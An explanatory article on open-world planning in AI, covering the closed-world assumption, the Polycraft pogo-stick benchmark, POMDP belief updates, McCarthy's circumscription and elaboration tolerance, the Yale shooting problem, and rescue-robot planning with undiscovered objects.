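# Open-world planning: how agents handle what their models leave out

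## What a planning agent takes for granted

Open-world planning is the part of artificial intelligence that deals with agents whose plans rest on an incomplete description of the world. A planning agent is a program, perhaps one that runs a robot or a game character, that works out a sequence of actions before carrying them out. To do this it needs a planning model, which is a description of states, objects and actions that it uses to predict what a plan will do. Engineers usually write the model by hand and can include only what they think of. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues) gives the example of a self-driving car that finds a bridge closed and would have to cross the river on a car ferry, but has nothing in its model that corresponds to one. An environment like this, which can contain objects,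 dynamics or rules absent from the agent's model, is called an open world.

### The pogo-stick problem

Much of the research uses one small problem, crafting a pogo stick in Polycraft World, a modification of the video game Minecraft. *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (Goss, Steininger and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, used in its SAIL-ON program on open-world agents. The agent starts in a field of 30 by 30 blocks with five trees and one crafting table. It chops wood, makes planks and sticks, uses a tap to draw rubber from a tree, and assembles the pogo stick. Later versions add diamonds, platinum, traders and a rival.

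*NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gives a complete model for a simplified version of the task on a flat grid. A state lists what the agent is facing and holding, how many of each item it carries, and how many of each object are in the field. The field starts with five trees, four diamond ores, four blocks of platinum, a crafting table, a trader and a rival, and the agent starts with an iron pickaxe and a tree tap. The goal is a condition that a state can meet, in this case that the agent carries at least one pogo stick.

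Actions enter the model as operators. An operator is the entry for one action, and it lists the action's preconditions (what must hold beforehand) and its effects (what the action changes). In plainer notation than the original, the operator for the final step is:

```
CRAFT POGO STICK
  preconditions:  agent faces the crafting table, one cell away
                  sticks ≥ 2    titanium blocks ≥ 1
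                  diamonds ≥ 1  rubber ≥ 1
  effects:        sticks − 2    titanium blocks − 1
                  diamonds − 1  rubber − 1
                  pogo sticks + 1
```

The planner has no other information about how to make a pogo stick. A plan is a sequence of operators in which each one's preconditions hold when its turn comes and the last state meets the goal. This one works:

1. Walk up to a tree and break it, for one log.
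2. Craft the log into four planks, and two of the planks into four sticks.
3. Take out the tree tap, walk up to another tree and collect rubber.
4. Switch to the pickaxe, walk up to a diamond ore and break it, for nine diamonds.
5. Walk up to a block of platinum, break it, walk to the trader and trade it for titanium.
6. Walk up to the crafting table and craft the pogo stick.

That makes sixteen operators when each is written out separately. The planner searches by applying an operator's effects to the description of the current state, checking which operators have become possible, and repeating this until it reaches a description that meets the goal.

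An operator only describes an action, so each one needs an executor, the low-level program or learned policy that carries it out in the world. In Goss and colleagues' planner, the high-level action of getting a wood block becomes three steps forward, a left turn and a blow at the block. Because of this division, the operators don't have to change when trees and tables are in different positions. But either the operator or the executor can go wrong. In one *NovelGym* variant, a fence surrounds every tree. Breaking a tree still yields a log, so that operator is still correct, but the executor for walking up to a tree no longer reaches it.

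### What the model leaves unsaid

The operator above does not rule out a second way of making pogo sticks, or a finished one lying behind the trees. Planners rule out both by assuming that anything the model does not state to be true is false, and that no unlisted objects exist. This is the closed-world assumption, which Reiter (1977) introduced for databases in *On Closed World Data Bases*. An airline's database lists the flights that exist, and a reader who finds no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse concludes that it does not fly there. Without the assumption, the database would also have to record what is false, which is laborious. In Reiter's toy example, with four teachers and three students, four facts record who teaches whom, and recording who does not would take eight more.

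Reiter acknowledged that the closed-world assumption presumes total knowledge of the domain, so anyone who is unsure whether a certain teacher has a certain student should not use it. Reiter thought most applications warranted the assumption. That seems fair for an airline's own timetable, since the airline decides what is in it, but an agent working in a field does not decide what is in the field.

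Strictly speaking, the part about unlisted objects is a separate assumption. In *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, Reiter (1981) calls the assumption that the only individuals are those in the database domain closure. The distinction shows up in the pogo-stick model, whose starting state explicitly lists zero safes and zero doors. An agent that found a safe could correct that number, but it would have no number to correct if it found a kind of object the designers never named.

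The example therefore takes for granted, among other things, which objects exist, and this assumption can fail without any visible trouble. One *NovelGym* variant puts a chest in the field that contains every ingredient for a pogo stick. The agents that start from a plan never look inside, because the old plan still works and they explore only after something has failed. Goel and colleagues do not count the chest as a novelty for these agents. That scoring is defensible, but the agent's model is still incomplete, and the agent has no evidence of this.

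The model also specifies what actions do, such as that breaking a tree yields a log, and these effects can change. In one variant, the agent must first select an axe; in another, no tree can be broken and logs come from the traders. Both failures look the same when they occur, since the agent hits the tree and nothing happens, but they require different corrections. An operator can also be wrong when the world hasn't changed. In the published model, the operator for planting a sapling removes a log from the inventory instead of the sapling, apparently by mistake. The error may have gone unnoticed because no plan for making a pogo stick uses saplings.

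The model includes traders and a rival as types of object, but its operators describe only the agent's own actions, so the agent plans as if the others will do nothing. If a thief takes the diamonds partway through a plan, the precondition for the next action no longer holds. A newcomer's effect on the plan can be harder to determine than a thief's. In the architecture paper, Goel and colleagues introduce a new trader called the supplier and consider three possibilities. The agent may no longer be able to get its ingredients without the supplier, the supplier may offer a shortcut, or the supplier may have no bearing on the task. The agent has to try dealing with the supplier to find out which is true.

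Finally, a planning agent takes the rules of its world for granted. Under the crafting operator, the crafting table works for anyone who stands in front of it with the right materials. If somebody has locked the table, every precondition in the model still holds, but the agent's attempt to craft a pogo stick fails. The model has no representation of locks, so it can't record the table as either locked or unlocked. *NovelGym* includes a similar case, in which the crafting table is on fire and the agent must put it out with a bucket of water from elsewhere in the field. The success rates of all four agents tested immediately fell from 100 per cent to zero.

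Planning researchers have tended to attribute such failures to something other than the model. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, observe that planning models are usually assumed to be correct by design. When a plan fails, the common remedies are to plan again from fresh sensor readings or to patch the plan, and neither changes the operators. This is the right response when diamonds have been stolen, but it doesn't help when the table is locked. The agent is already in position with all its materials, so it again plans to craft a pogo stick.

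In *Lecture slides for Acting, Planning, and Learning*, Nau lists the assumptions of classical planning, among them a static world, a single actor and deterministic outcomes, and grants that most real environments violate them. He defends these simplifications as acceptable if the resulting errors are infrequent and do little harm. That seems reasonable, though it leaves open how an agent could tell that its errors have become frequent.

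### Why probabilities do not close the gap

Two standard models are less rigid than this example because they allow for chance. A Markov decision process (MDP) gives, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state, along with a reward. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) extends this to agents that cannot see the state directly and receive only observations, whose probabilities depend on the state and the last action.

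Both help with a great deal of ordinary uncertainty. But Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define the planning problem as finding the best behaviour given "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", and the mathematics holds them to it. A POMDP agent keeps a belief *b*, which assigns a probability to every state on the model's list. After an action *a* and an observation *o*, the new probability of a state *s′* is

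b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

where *T* is the probability of moving from *s* to *s′*, *O* is the probability of observing *o* on arrival in *s′*, and the sum runs over all listed states. Dividing by Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*), the overall probability of the observation, makes the new belief add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent in a corridor of four cells, with the goal in the third. When the agent tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. It starts out equally likely to be in any of the three cells other than the goal. After it tries to move east and does not see the goal, it assigns probabilities of 10, 45, 0 and 45 per cent to the four cells. After a second such move, the probabilities are about 10, 16, 0 and 74 per cent. The agent only ever divides probability among these four cells, so if the corridor has a fifth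 cell that the map omits, no observations will lead the agent to assign it any probability.

In the locked table example, suppose the designer has allowed for crafting to fail one time in twenty, and the agent fails ten times in a row. Under the model, the chance of that is about one in ten trillion. But the model includes only working tables, so after each failure the division restores the agent's full confidence that the table works and that it has been unlucky. The denominator is the probability the model gave to the observation, so a run of small denominators is a warning that the model may be wrong. The update uses each denominator to rescale the belief and then discards it. If the agent receives an observation to which the model gives probability zero, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined.

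It helps to keep three situations apart, and breaking a tree can illustrate them all.

- The outcomes are known but their probabilities are not. The model allows for a log or for nothing, and nobody has measured how often each occurs. The agent can count. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from trial and reward, handles this well, although Mohan and colleagues point out that its standard algorithms expect the probabilities to stay put.
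- The outcome is on the list and rare. The model gives "nothing" a chance of one in a hundred, and it happens. The agent should shrug and strike again.
- The outcome is not on the list. In another *NovelGym* variant, striking a tree sometimes makes logs drop somewhere else in the field. An agent that checks only its inventory will record this as "nothing". Its estimate of failure climbs, and it may give up on trees while the logs lie around it.

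With more data, an agent can learn the probabilities of the outcomes in its model, but if the model omits an outcome, more data can make the problem worse by making the agent steadily more confident in the wrong model.

A designer could add an entry for "something else", and *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014) does roughly this for actions. The agent's model allows for actions not yet discovered, and a special *explore* action may reveal one. A function *D*(*j*, *t*) gives the probability that the *t*-th attempt succeeds after *t* − 1 failures, if *j* actions remain undiscovered. Whether the agent can learn to act near-optimally, and how quickly, depends on *D*. If discovery is too unlikely, the agent may never learn to do so. If discovery is somewhat likelier, learning is possible but can take exponential time. If it is likely enough, polynomial time suffices.

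This is progress, but the agent has to know from the start that it is unaware of some things, and the designer has to supply *D*, which is in effect a forecast of how easily the unknown can be discovered. An agent that suspects nothing carries on without the missing actions. Halpern and colleagues also consider unlisted states a minor problem, because an agent that reaches a new state can add it to the list and continue with standard methods. That is true when the new state looks new, but a locked table may look just like an open one.

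### Detection, characterization, accommodation

Mohan and colleagues divide the work of an open-world agent into three jobs. Detection is judging that something in the world no longer fits the agent's model. Characterization is describing the change in terms the agent can reason with. Accommodation is changing the model or the behaviour so that the agent performs acceptably again.

Another *NovelGym* variant shows how detection, characterization and accommodation differ. Its traders deal with an agent only when one empty cell lies between them, so an agent that has always traded from the next cell is refused repeatedly. Detection means concluding that the refusals aren't just bad luck. The refusals would look the same if the traders had stopped trading altogether, so characterization means finding out that distance is the cause. To accommodate the change, the agent can correct the precondition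 of its trade operator and plan again.

An agent does not always have to do all of these jobs. Goel and colleagues remark that a detour might lead the car straight onto the ferry, and it would cross the river without having detected anything. If there is only a road sign suggesting the ferry, the car has to work out what the sign means.

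## Writing models that can take new exceptions

The designer can account for the locked crafting table by adding a precondition to the operator that requires an unlocked table. But the table could also catch fire or lose a leg, and each of these exceptions needs another precondition. The designer can't list them all, and even a long partial list would be a burden because the agent would have to check every item before it crafted anything.

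### The qualification problem

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, met the same problem in an example about a rowing boat. He wanted programs to hold common-sense knowledge as sentences of logic and to deduce from them what to do. One such sentence would give the conditions for crossing a river by boat. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy points out that the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and that they must fit each other. Each added condition makes the rule harder to apply, and anyone can still think of another. McCarthy called this the qualification problem.

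Two related problems concern an action's effects rather than its preconditions. The frame problem is how to express everything that an action leaves unchanged without writing a sentence for each item. The ramification problem is how to express indirect effects, as when someone drives to the airport and the luggage in the car goes too. Operators like those in the pogo-stick model handle the frame problem with the convention that anything their effects don't mention stays the same. The convention for preconditions is that the list is complete, but the locked table is an exception that the list leaves out.

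McCarthy's main illustration is an old puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river, and a boat that holds two is available. If the cannibals on either bank outnumber the missionaries, they will eat the missionaries there. How can all six cross? Programs usually follow Saul Amarel, who described each state by three digits: the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank. The program searches for a path from 331 to 000, which takes eleven crossings.

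McCarthy imagines posing the puzzle to a dunce, who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using the bridge. Once the puzzler has ruled out bridges, the dunce proposes a helicopter and then a winged horse. Shown the official solution, the dunce objects that the boat may leak or that a sea monster may swallow it. The puzzle mentions none of these possibilities, but all of them are consistent with it as originally stated. McCarthy wanted a way of reasoning that would lead from the ordinary statement to Amarel's three digits, as people manage to do, without having to list everything that is absent.

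He considered using probabilities and rejected the idea. It is hard to estimate the probability of a bridge given these six people beside a river. More importantly, people settle on the normal reading before they think of the bridge or the monster, so they have nothing yet to assign a probability to. The POMDP agent in its corridor has the same limitation.

### Assuming that nothing is wrong

Ordinary logic doesn't help here because it is monotonic, meaning that a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more are added. If the puzzle as stated implied that the boat was usable, it would still imply this after someone mentioned a leak.

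McCarthy's alternative is circumscription, a rule for assuming that the only things with a certain property are those that can be shown from the facts to have it. If the facts include three blocks, a program can conclude that there are no others, but that conclusion no longer follows if a fourth block is added. Reiter's closed-world assumption works similarly but covers a whole database at once, whereas a program that uses circumscription chooses which properties to apply it to and when.

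Let *A* be the facts and *P* the property. Circumscribing *P* in *A* adds every sentence of the form

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

where *A*(Φ) is the facts with Φ written in place of *P*. In words, suppose that everything with Φ also has *P*, and that Φ would satisfy all that the facts say about *P*. Then nothing has *P* except the things that have Φ.

To use this on the boat, the rule for crossing needs an all-purpose exception. In the 1980 paper, the exception is a "something" that may prevent the action. McCarthy (1986), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, relies mostly on abnormality instead, which later papers write as *Ab*. With an abnormality condition, the boat needs four sentences:

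```
(1)  Boat(x) and not Ab(x)  →  x can cross the river
(2)  Leaks(x)               →  Ab(x)
(3)  LacksOars(x)           →  Ab(x)
(4)  Boat(b)
```

The reasoning below follows McCarthy's worked example, in which a program planning to move a block must assume that nothing prevents the move.

1. Sentences 2 and 3 say what makes a thing abnormal. Circumscribe *Ab* in them, taking "leaks or lacks oars" as Φ. The result is that only things that leak or lack oars are abnormal.
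2. No sentence asserts that anything leaks or lacks oars. Circumscribe these two properties as well, taking for Φ a property that nothing has. The result is that nothing leaks and nothing lacks oars.
3. The boat *b* is therefore not abnormal, and by sentence 1 it can cross.
4. Now add a fifth sentence, Leaks(*b*). Any Φ that stands in for "leaks" must now hold of *b*, so the program can no longer derive that nothing leaks. By sentence 2, *b* is abnormal. Sentence 1 doesn't apply to abnormal boats, and the program has lost its grounds for concluding that *b* can cross.

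The original four sentences all remain. The program also hasn't inferred that the boat *can't* cross, which seems right, since a leaky boat may get there if somebody bails out the water.

Puzzle solvers assume by convention that nothing relevant is missing, so they can treat the result as proved. McCarthy grants that on a real river bank the result would only be a hypothesis, and that a cautious program might look for more facts before acting on it. The result also depends on whether the program collected all the relevant sentences and on which predicates they use. The same facts about a stack of blocks can lead to different conclusions depending on whether they are written with "on" or "above".

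### The Yale shooting problem

The same trick seemed to solve the frame problem. A designer could write one rule, that every fact survives every action unless something is abnormal, and then minimize abnormality. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this at Yale on a very short story. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, and a shot from a loaded gun kills and is abnormal with respect to staying alive. No axiom makes waiting abnormal. Readers expect the person to die, but two histories satisfy the axioms with minimal abnormality.

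| | Intended history | Unintended history |
|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun unloaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends a life | the wait unloads the gun |

Every history has at least one abnormality, and neither of these two histories' sets of abnormalities contains the other, so both count as minimal. Circumscription supports only what is true in every minimal history, so here it supports only the conclusion that the person is either dead or alive. A planner would have the same trouble with the boat. Suppose the agent plans to mend the boat, wait, and row across. If the plan works, crossing changes the agent's location, which counts as one abnormality. But if the boat springs a leak during the wait and never leaves, that is also one abnormality, so the planner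 can't conclude that its plan will work.

Hanks and McDermott got the same result from Reiter's default logic and from a logic that McDermott had helped devise. They discuss repairing this by minimizing abnormality in order of time, which Yoav Shoham called chronological minimality. The reasoner starts at the beginning and assumes that each step is normal unless the facts so far rule that out. Nothing rules out a normal wait, so the gun stays loaded, and the only abnormality occurs at the shot. Vladimir Lifschitz expressed this preference in a version of circumscription.

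Hanks and McDermott were not satisfied, because circumscription had promised one general rule that would minimize the right things in any subject, and now somebody had to work out the right order for each problem and encode it. They argued that the answers came from the ordering and that the logic added little. This is a strong objection, and they noted that even this ordering could mislead, since the gun may well be unloaded if years pass between the wait and the shot. McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, adds that the method is safe only for predicting forwards, without premises about the future. An agent that later learns that the victim survived, and wants to know why, has such a premise.

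Baker and Ginsberg (1989) proposed a later repair in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*: whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. Lee (2005), in *Automated Reasoning about Actions*, builds on a logic by Norman McCain and Hudson Turner in which every fact must have a cause. This rules out the unintended history, because nothing causes the gun to unload. The Yale problem therefore has solutions, but writing "unless abnormal" into each rule is not enough to get the intended conclusions.

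### Changing the puzzle

In *Elaboration Tolerance*, first presented in 1998, McCarthy asks how well a model can absorb corrections of all kinds, including exceptions to rules. A formalism is elaboration tolerant to the extent that people can conveniently modify a set of facts written in it to account for new phenomena or changed circumstances. Ideally, they only add sentences. Changing a number in an existing sentence is worse, and giving a predicate an extra argument is worse still. McCarthy compares editing existing sentences to brain surgery, because the editor has to find the right sentence and know its exact form.

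Amarel's version of the puzzle has very little elaboration tolerance because its axioms fix the set of states in advance. It calculates the number of missionaries on the far bank by subtracting the number on the near bank from three, so it can't represent a missionary who arrives later. McCarthy lists about twenty changes to the puzzle that a person would handle easily.

In one version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, there is an oar on each bank, and the boat needs both oars to carry two people. Modeling this version only requires adding sentences to the original model. One new sentence makes a crossing abnormal if the people in the boat outnumber the oars. Others state where the oars are and describe the action of putting one in the boat. A cannibal can then row across alone to get the second oar, after which the original solution works.

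Another version of the missionaries and cannibals puzzle has four of each, which makes it unsolvable. One added sentence is enough to make this change in English. In ordinary logic, the new sentence would contradict the original number, so somebody has to go through the axioms and replace the right threes. The original wording also matters. If it had set the boat's capacity at one less than the number of missionaries, the same change would have raised the capacity to three, and the puzzle would still have a solution.

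The third change, which is more drastic, lets three missionaries alone with a cannibal convert him. The original axioms treat being a missionary as permanent, so the predicate has no time argument. Adding one means changing every sentence that uses the predicate. If the language has separate types for missionaries and cannibals, adding a time argument won't be enough. The pogo-stick model has this weakness because "trader" is a type of object there, so it can't represent a trader who turns into a thief. McCarthy suspected that making every property depend on time from the start would lead to an infinite regress. He admitted he did not know how to write a formalization that would tolerate even most of the changes on his list.

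### Attempts at the whole list

Lifschitz (2000), in *Missionaries and Cannibals in the Causal Calculator*, formalized ten of the changes for a program that finds plans from causal rules. He put what they had in common into one part that never changed, and each variant added a few lines to it. Lee then gave the rules escape clauses of their own. In slightly plainer notation, this is how the boat comes to hold three people:

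```
common part:    capacity of boat = 2   unless ab10
added lines:    ab10
                capacity of boat = 3   unless ab14
```

A new number can thus be added without rewriting the model, although the editor still has to know that *ab10* is the label to switch on. Conversion can be added too. Lee's model, like Lifschitz's, counts people instead of naming them, so a conversion adds one to the missionaries and takes one from the cannibals. With four missionaries and four cannibals, only the query changes. Whether a change forces a rewrite therefore depends a good deal on how the first author described the puzzle.

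Lee's program also revealed a mistake in McCarthy's paper. McCarthy had written that four missionaries and four cannibals could cross with a boat that holds three, but five of each could not. The program found an eleven-step plan for five of each and showed that six of each can never cross, and McCarthy corrected the paper.

Lee's hardest case was a change he devised himself, adding a second boat that holds one person. Suppose a single cannibal is on the left bank with the larger boat. The original model needs no explicit rule to stop two cannibals from leaving, because that would leave minus one cannibal behind, which the model forbids. With a second boat, another cannibal can arrive at the same moment, so the count is zero, which the model allows. Lee had to add a rule that no more people may leave a place than are there. The original model was correct only because there was one boat, and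 nothing in it recorded that dependence. Additions were enough to fix the model, but a person had to notice the problem first.

Gustafsson and Kvarnström (2004), in *Elaboration Tolerance through Object-Orientation*, covered all nineteen changes then on the list. They borrowed classes from programming, so that a new kind of boat inherits the rules for boats and can replace any of them. As a test, they wrote the limit of two passengers into the original boat. To change it, they defined a subclass with an adjustable capacity and overrode that one rule. Their system found plans for seventeen of the variants, given the length of each plan in advance. The other two have no solution, though the system did not prove this.

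### What a default gives the agent

Suppose the designer of the pogo-stick model had written the crafting rule with an abnormality condition, so that any table that is not abnormal works. The agent can then assume by default that a table works, without checking for locks, fire or missing legs. If crafting fails with all the materials in place, the agent can deduce by ordinary logic that the table is abnormal and look for another one. An agent with the plain operator would plan to use the same table again. McCarthy thought it important that a language could express sentences like "there is something else wrong with the boat". This is useful to an agent with an incomplete model because it can record that something is wrong before anyone knows what.

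But the label "abnormal" doesn't identify a lock or give the agent a reason to look for a key. An agent told that the table is locked can use this only if its language has a term for "locked" and a rule connecting that term with *Ab*. An agent without the term has a harder problem, which no default solves. If nothing visibly fails, as with the unopened chest of ingredients, minimizing abnormality just reinforces the agent's belief that everything is normal. In the work on McCarthy's puzzle, people wrote all the new sentences. McCarthy was asking what an editor must add to get a desired effect, not how an agent could find the addition by itself.

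Defenders of these methods can reply that every correction has to be made somewhere, and that a model made of separate parts at least keeps the revision local. A human editor or a program repairing its own model then has fewer places to search. Gustafsson and Kvarnström's results partly support this reply, although they already had McCarthy's list when they designed their classes. To add a bridge to the description of the river, they only needed a new class of place, with a capacity and connections to both banks. But the part of the system that chose the moves also contained a rule, added to save time, that the boat must never be empty in the middle of a plan. People can cross a bridge without the boat, so Gustafsson and Kvarnström had to switch that rule off as well.

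## Planning with objects not yet discovered

The description of the river had no term for a bridge. A model can also be incomplete in a milder way, when it has a term for a kind of object but doesn't list which objects of that kind exist. A rescue robot at the door of a damaged building may have a good definition of an injured person but no information about whether anyone is inside.

Suppose the robot's goal is to report every injured person. Planners traditionally handle "every" by expanding the goal into a list, so if the model records Ann and Bob as injured, the goal becomes "Ann is reported and Bob is reported". Golden, Etzioni and Weld point out in *Omnipotence Without Omniscience* (1994) that this is safe only if the model includes everyone. At the start, the rescue robot's model includes nobody. The list is empty, so the planner counts the goal as already achieved and returns a plan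 with no steps.

The planner's reasoning is valid under its assumption of domain closure, which is that the listed individuals are the only ones. Simply dropping the assumption doesn't help much, because if unlisted people might always exist, the robot can never establish that it has reported everyone, however long it searches.

### Recording where the list is complete

Golden and colleagues found a position in between. Their planner, XII, controlled a "softbot", a program that pursued goals by issuing commands to the Unix operating system. It kept two databases. One held facts about files, and the other held local closed-world statements, each of which records that the first database is complete on some topic. For example, the command `ls -a` lists every file in a directory. After running it in the directory /tex, the softbot stored the files it found and added the statement

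LCW(parent.dir(f, /tex))

which means that if any file *f* is in /tex, the database already contains that fact. To find out whether a statement is true, the softbot then goes through these steps:

1. If the statement is in the database of facts, return the truth value recorded there.
2. If it is missing, check whether a local closed-world statement covers it. If one does, the statement is false.
3. Otherwise it is unknown, and the softbot may need to look.

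Sensing adds to the agent's record of where its information is complete, but other actions can remove entries from that record. If the softbot compresses a file in /tex, it still has the full list of files but no longer knows all their lengths. Moving in a new file of unknown length has the same effect, while moving a file out leaves the information complete. XII checks whether any step in a plan would destroy complete information that a later step needs, and it can repair such a plan, for instance by measuring the new file.

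This prevents the goal from being trivially satisfied when the agent knows of no objects. When asked to print every file in /papers, XII first runs `ls -a` to get a complete list, then expands "every" and plans to print each file. A rescue robot built this way would have to search the rooms before it could conclude that it had reported everyone.

An agent can also use the same record to tell when further searching is pointless. Golden and colleagues gave the softbot 22 file-handling problems, nine of which had no solution. With local closed-world statements, it executed 55 steps in 109 seconds. Without them, it executed 724 steps in 966 seconds and ran out of time on eight problems. The gap was smaller on a second set of 14 problems, all solvable, where it executed 55 steps with the statements and 140 without. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from giving up quickly on unsolvable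 problems.

Unix suits this approach because `ls -a` returns every file in a directory, and XII assumes that its information is correct and that nobody else is changing the files. A camera sweep of a room can miss someone behind a desk. If the designer has declared the sweep exhaustive, the robot then changes the claim that someone is there from "unknown" to "false", which is worse than not having looked. Later work improved the logic. *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) kept inference complete and tractable even with an unknown or infinite set of objects, but no inference procedure can determine whether the sweep was thorough.

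### Goals about people nobody has listed

XII's records show where the softbot has finished looking, but they don't help it decide whether a search is worth the trouble. That matters to a robot with a deadline. Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues (2010), in *Integrating a Closed World Planner with an Open World Robot*, addressed this with the open world quantified goal, which describes objects the robot might find and what finding them would be worth. In plainer notation than the original, their example is:

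```
OPEN GOAL
  for every zone z
    sense for:    a human h
    closed when:  the robot has looked for h in z
    facts:        h is injured;  h is in z
    goal:         h is reported as injured in z
    reward:       100 points, soft
```

The planner may skip a soft goal but must achieve a hard one. It looks for the plan with the highest net benefit, which is the total reward minus the cost of the actions.

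The planner still makes the closed-world assumption, so Talamadupula and colleagues give it hypothetical objects to plan with. When the robot detects a doorway, the system adds a room to the map and a stand-in for a person. It records as facts that the stand-in is injured and in that room, and offers 100 points for reporting it. The planner can then produce an ordinary plan to enter, look and report. The robot receives only the steps up to the look, since the rest depends on what it sees. Once it has looked, the goal's closing condition is met, and the system deletes the stand-in and the goal. Without that condition, the robot could keep returning to an empty room to try for the 100 points.

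Talamadupula and colleagues tested this on a wheeled robot that had to reach the end of a corridor by a deadline. It passed three rooms: one with a green box representing an injured person, one with a blue box representing a healthy person, and one that was empty. They ran it sixteen times, once for each combination of a short or long deadline, action costs or none, a reward for reporting or none, and a soft or hard reporting goal.

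| Reporting goal | Deadline of 100 units | Deadline of 200 units |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, with reward | searches the first room only | searches all three rooms |
| Soft, no reward | searches no rooms | searches no rooms |
| Hard | searches the first room, then has no feasible plan | searches all three rooms |

The bottom left result shows why the goal should be soft. The planner assumes another hypothetical casualty at every doorway, and if it must report them all, it soon has more reports to make than time allows. At the second room it had no feasible plan, although nobody in that room was injured.

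Adding action costs, however, did not change the result of any run. The robot never encountered a room that was worth entering without action costs but not with them, so the tests don't show how well the planner weighs the benefit of looking in a room against the cost.

### Five rooms

An invented example can fill this in. A corridor has five rooms, each with an independent 0.2 chance of containing one injured person. A report earns 100 points, a look costs 15, and nothing else has a cost. On average, a look is worth

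0.2 × 100 − 15 = 5 points

so searching all five rooms gains 25 points on average. It is a gamble, because about one time in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33) every room is empty and the robot loses 75.

A planner that assumes somebody is in each room ignores the actual probability of 0.2. It values each look at 100 − 15 = 85 points and searches, which is the right decision here. If the probability falls to 0.1, a look loses 5 points on average, but the planner still values it at 85 and searches.

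| Planner | Value it gives a look | Average result if the chance is 0.2 | Average result if the chance is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes no unlisted people | −15 | 0 (doesn't search) | 0 (doesn't search) |
| Assumes a person in every room | 85 | 25 | −25 |
| Uses the true chance | 5 or −5 | 25 | 0 (doesn't search) |

Optimism also distorts choices between tasks. Suppose the robot has time either to search the corridor or to carry a stretcher for a guaranteed 40 points. The optimistic planner calculates that the search is worth 425 points and chooses it over the stretcher, although the search is really worth 25.

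Talamadupula and colleagues note that a planner with probabilities for the conditions could compute the expected net benefit instead of optimistically assuming that the conditions hold. The argument for optimism is that a rescue team may not have those probabilities, and a robot that assumes somebody is there will at least go and look.

A wrong assumption does more harm if the robot can't recover from it. In *How Much Does a Household Robot Need to Know*, Nebel, Dornhege and Hertle consider a robot tidying a home with more than 10,000 objects. The robot knows what types of object there are, but not how many objects. Planning over an unlimited supply of objects is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. They suggest planning with the known objects, then adding each new one on discovery and planning again. When outcomes are uncertain, they likewise favour following an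 optimistic plan and replanning if it fails. This is sound if the robot can never reach a dead end, a state from which it can no longer achieve the goal. Searching an empty room, for example, is a dead end only if the robot runs out of battery there.

Nebel and colleagues also propose rewording universal goals, for example as "remove all known objects from all known tables". This works for tidying up, where the robot comes across most objects anyway. For the rescue robot, it brings back the original problem, because "report all known injured people" gives the robot no reason to leave the door.

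### Models with an unknown number of objects

The obvious improvement is to put the probabilities into the model. *Abstract Planning for Reactive Robots* (Joshi, Schermerhorn and colleagues, 2012) does this for nearly the same rescue task, with an operator for looking in a room. Looking finds nothing with probability 0.5, a healthy person with probability 0.25 and an injured person with probability 0.25. In this model, looking in effect creates the person, which is an odd description of the world, but the probabilities are correct as long as the robot looks only once in each room and remembers the result.

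Joshi and colleagues' planner took about four hours to compute a policy (a rule that gives an action for every state) that applied to any map. The robot then chose each action in about a tenth of a second and achieved its goals in all ten test layouts. The policy still worked even though the operator allowed for one person per look and the real robot could see two boxes at once.

In *Open World Planning for Robots via Hindsight Optimization*, Kiesel, Burns and colleagues (2012) called it ad hoc to assume that every room contains a person, and they also wanted to avoid hours of computation. Their robot randomly fills in the unknown part of the building many times. Each sample is a complete world in which an ordinary planner can find the best plan, and the robot takes the action with the best average result across the samples. They ran it ten times at each of three deadlines. With one minute,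 the robot found at least one person in six of the ten runs. With ten minutes, it found at least one person in every run and three people in three of the runs.

They acknowledge that the samples may miss rare possibilities. The method also has a subtler bias, because it plans in each sampled world as if everyone's location were known. Suppose each of the five rooms has a 0.1 chance of being occupied, and the robot must either look in the first room or leave for good. The first look is worth −5 points on average. But in each sample the planner visits only the occupied rooms among the other four, which adds an average of 4 × 0.1 × 85 = 34 points. It therefore values going in at 29 points, against 0 for leaving, so the robot goes in. By the same reasoning, the robot keeps looking until only one room is left, and it loses 20 points on average.

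A POMDP handles this properly, since its plans can depend only on what the agent has observed. But a standard POMDP has a fixed list of states, which limits it to what *Tru-POMDP* (2025) calls "closed-domain" problems. Open-universe models relax this restriction. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, Braz and colleagues, 2012) describes them as models for situations with an unknown number of objects and uncertainty about which object is which. Such a model is a random procedure for generating worlds. For the rescue task, it might first draw a number of people, then a room and a state of health for each. Different draws contain different numbers of people, so the agent's belief covers worlds of different sizes. In the four-cell corridor, an open-universe agent could give a fifth cell some probability if its model allowed corridors to vary in length.

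*First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2014) extended a language for such recipes to decision problems. The method can solve problems such as seeing a new object and picking it up, which earlier formalisms could not represent. Much of the difficulty is specifying what the agent can observe and do. The recipe may generate a "person 7", but a robot can't act on that name. It has to identify people by what it has observed, for instance as the person it just saw by the window.

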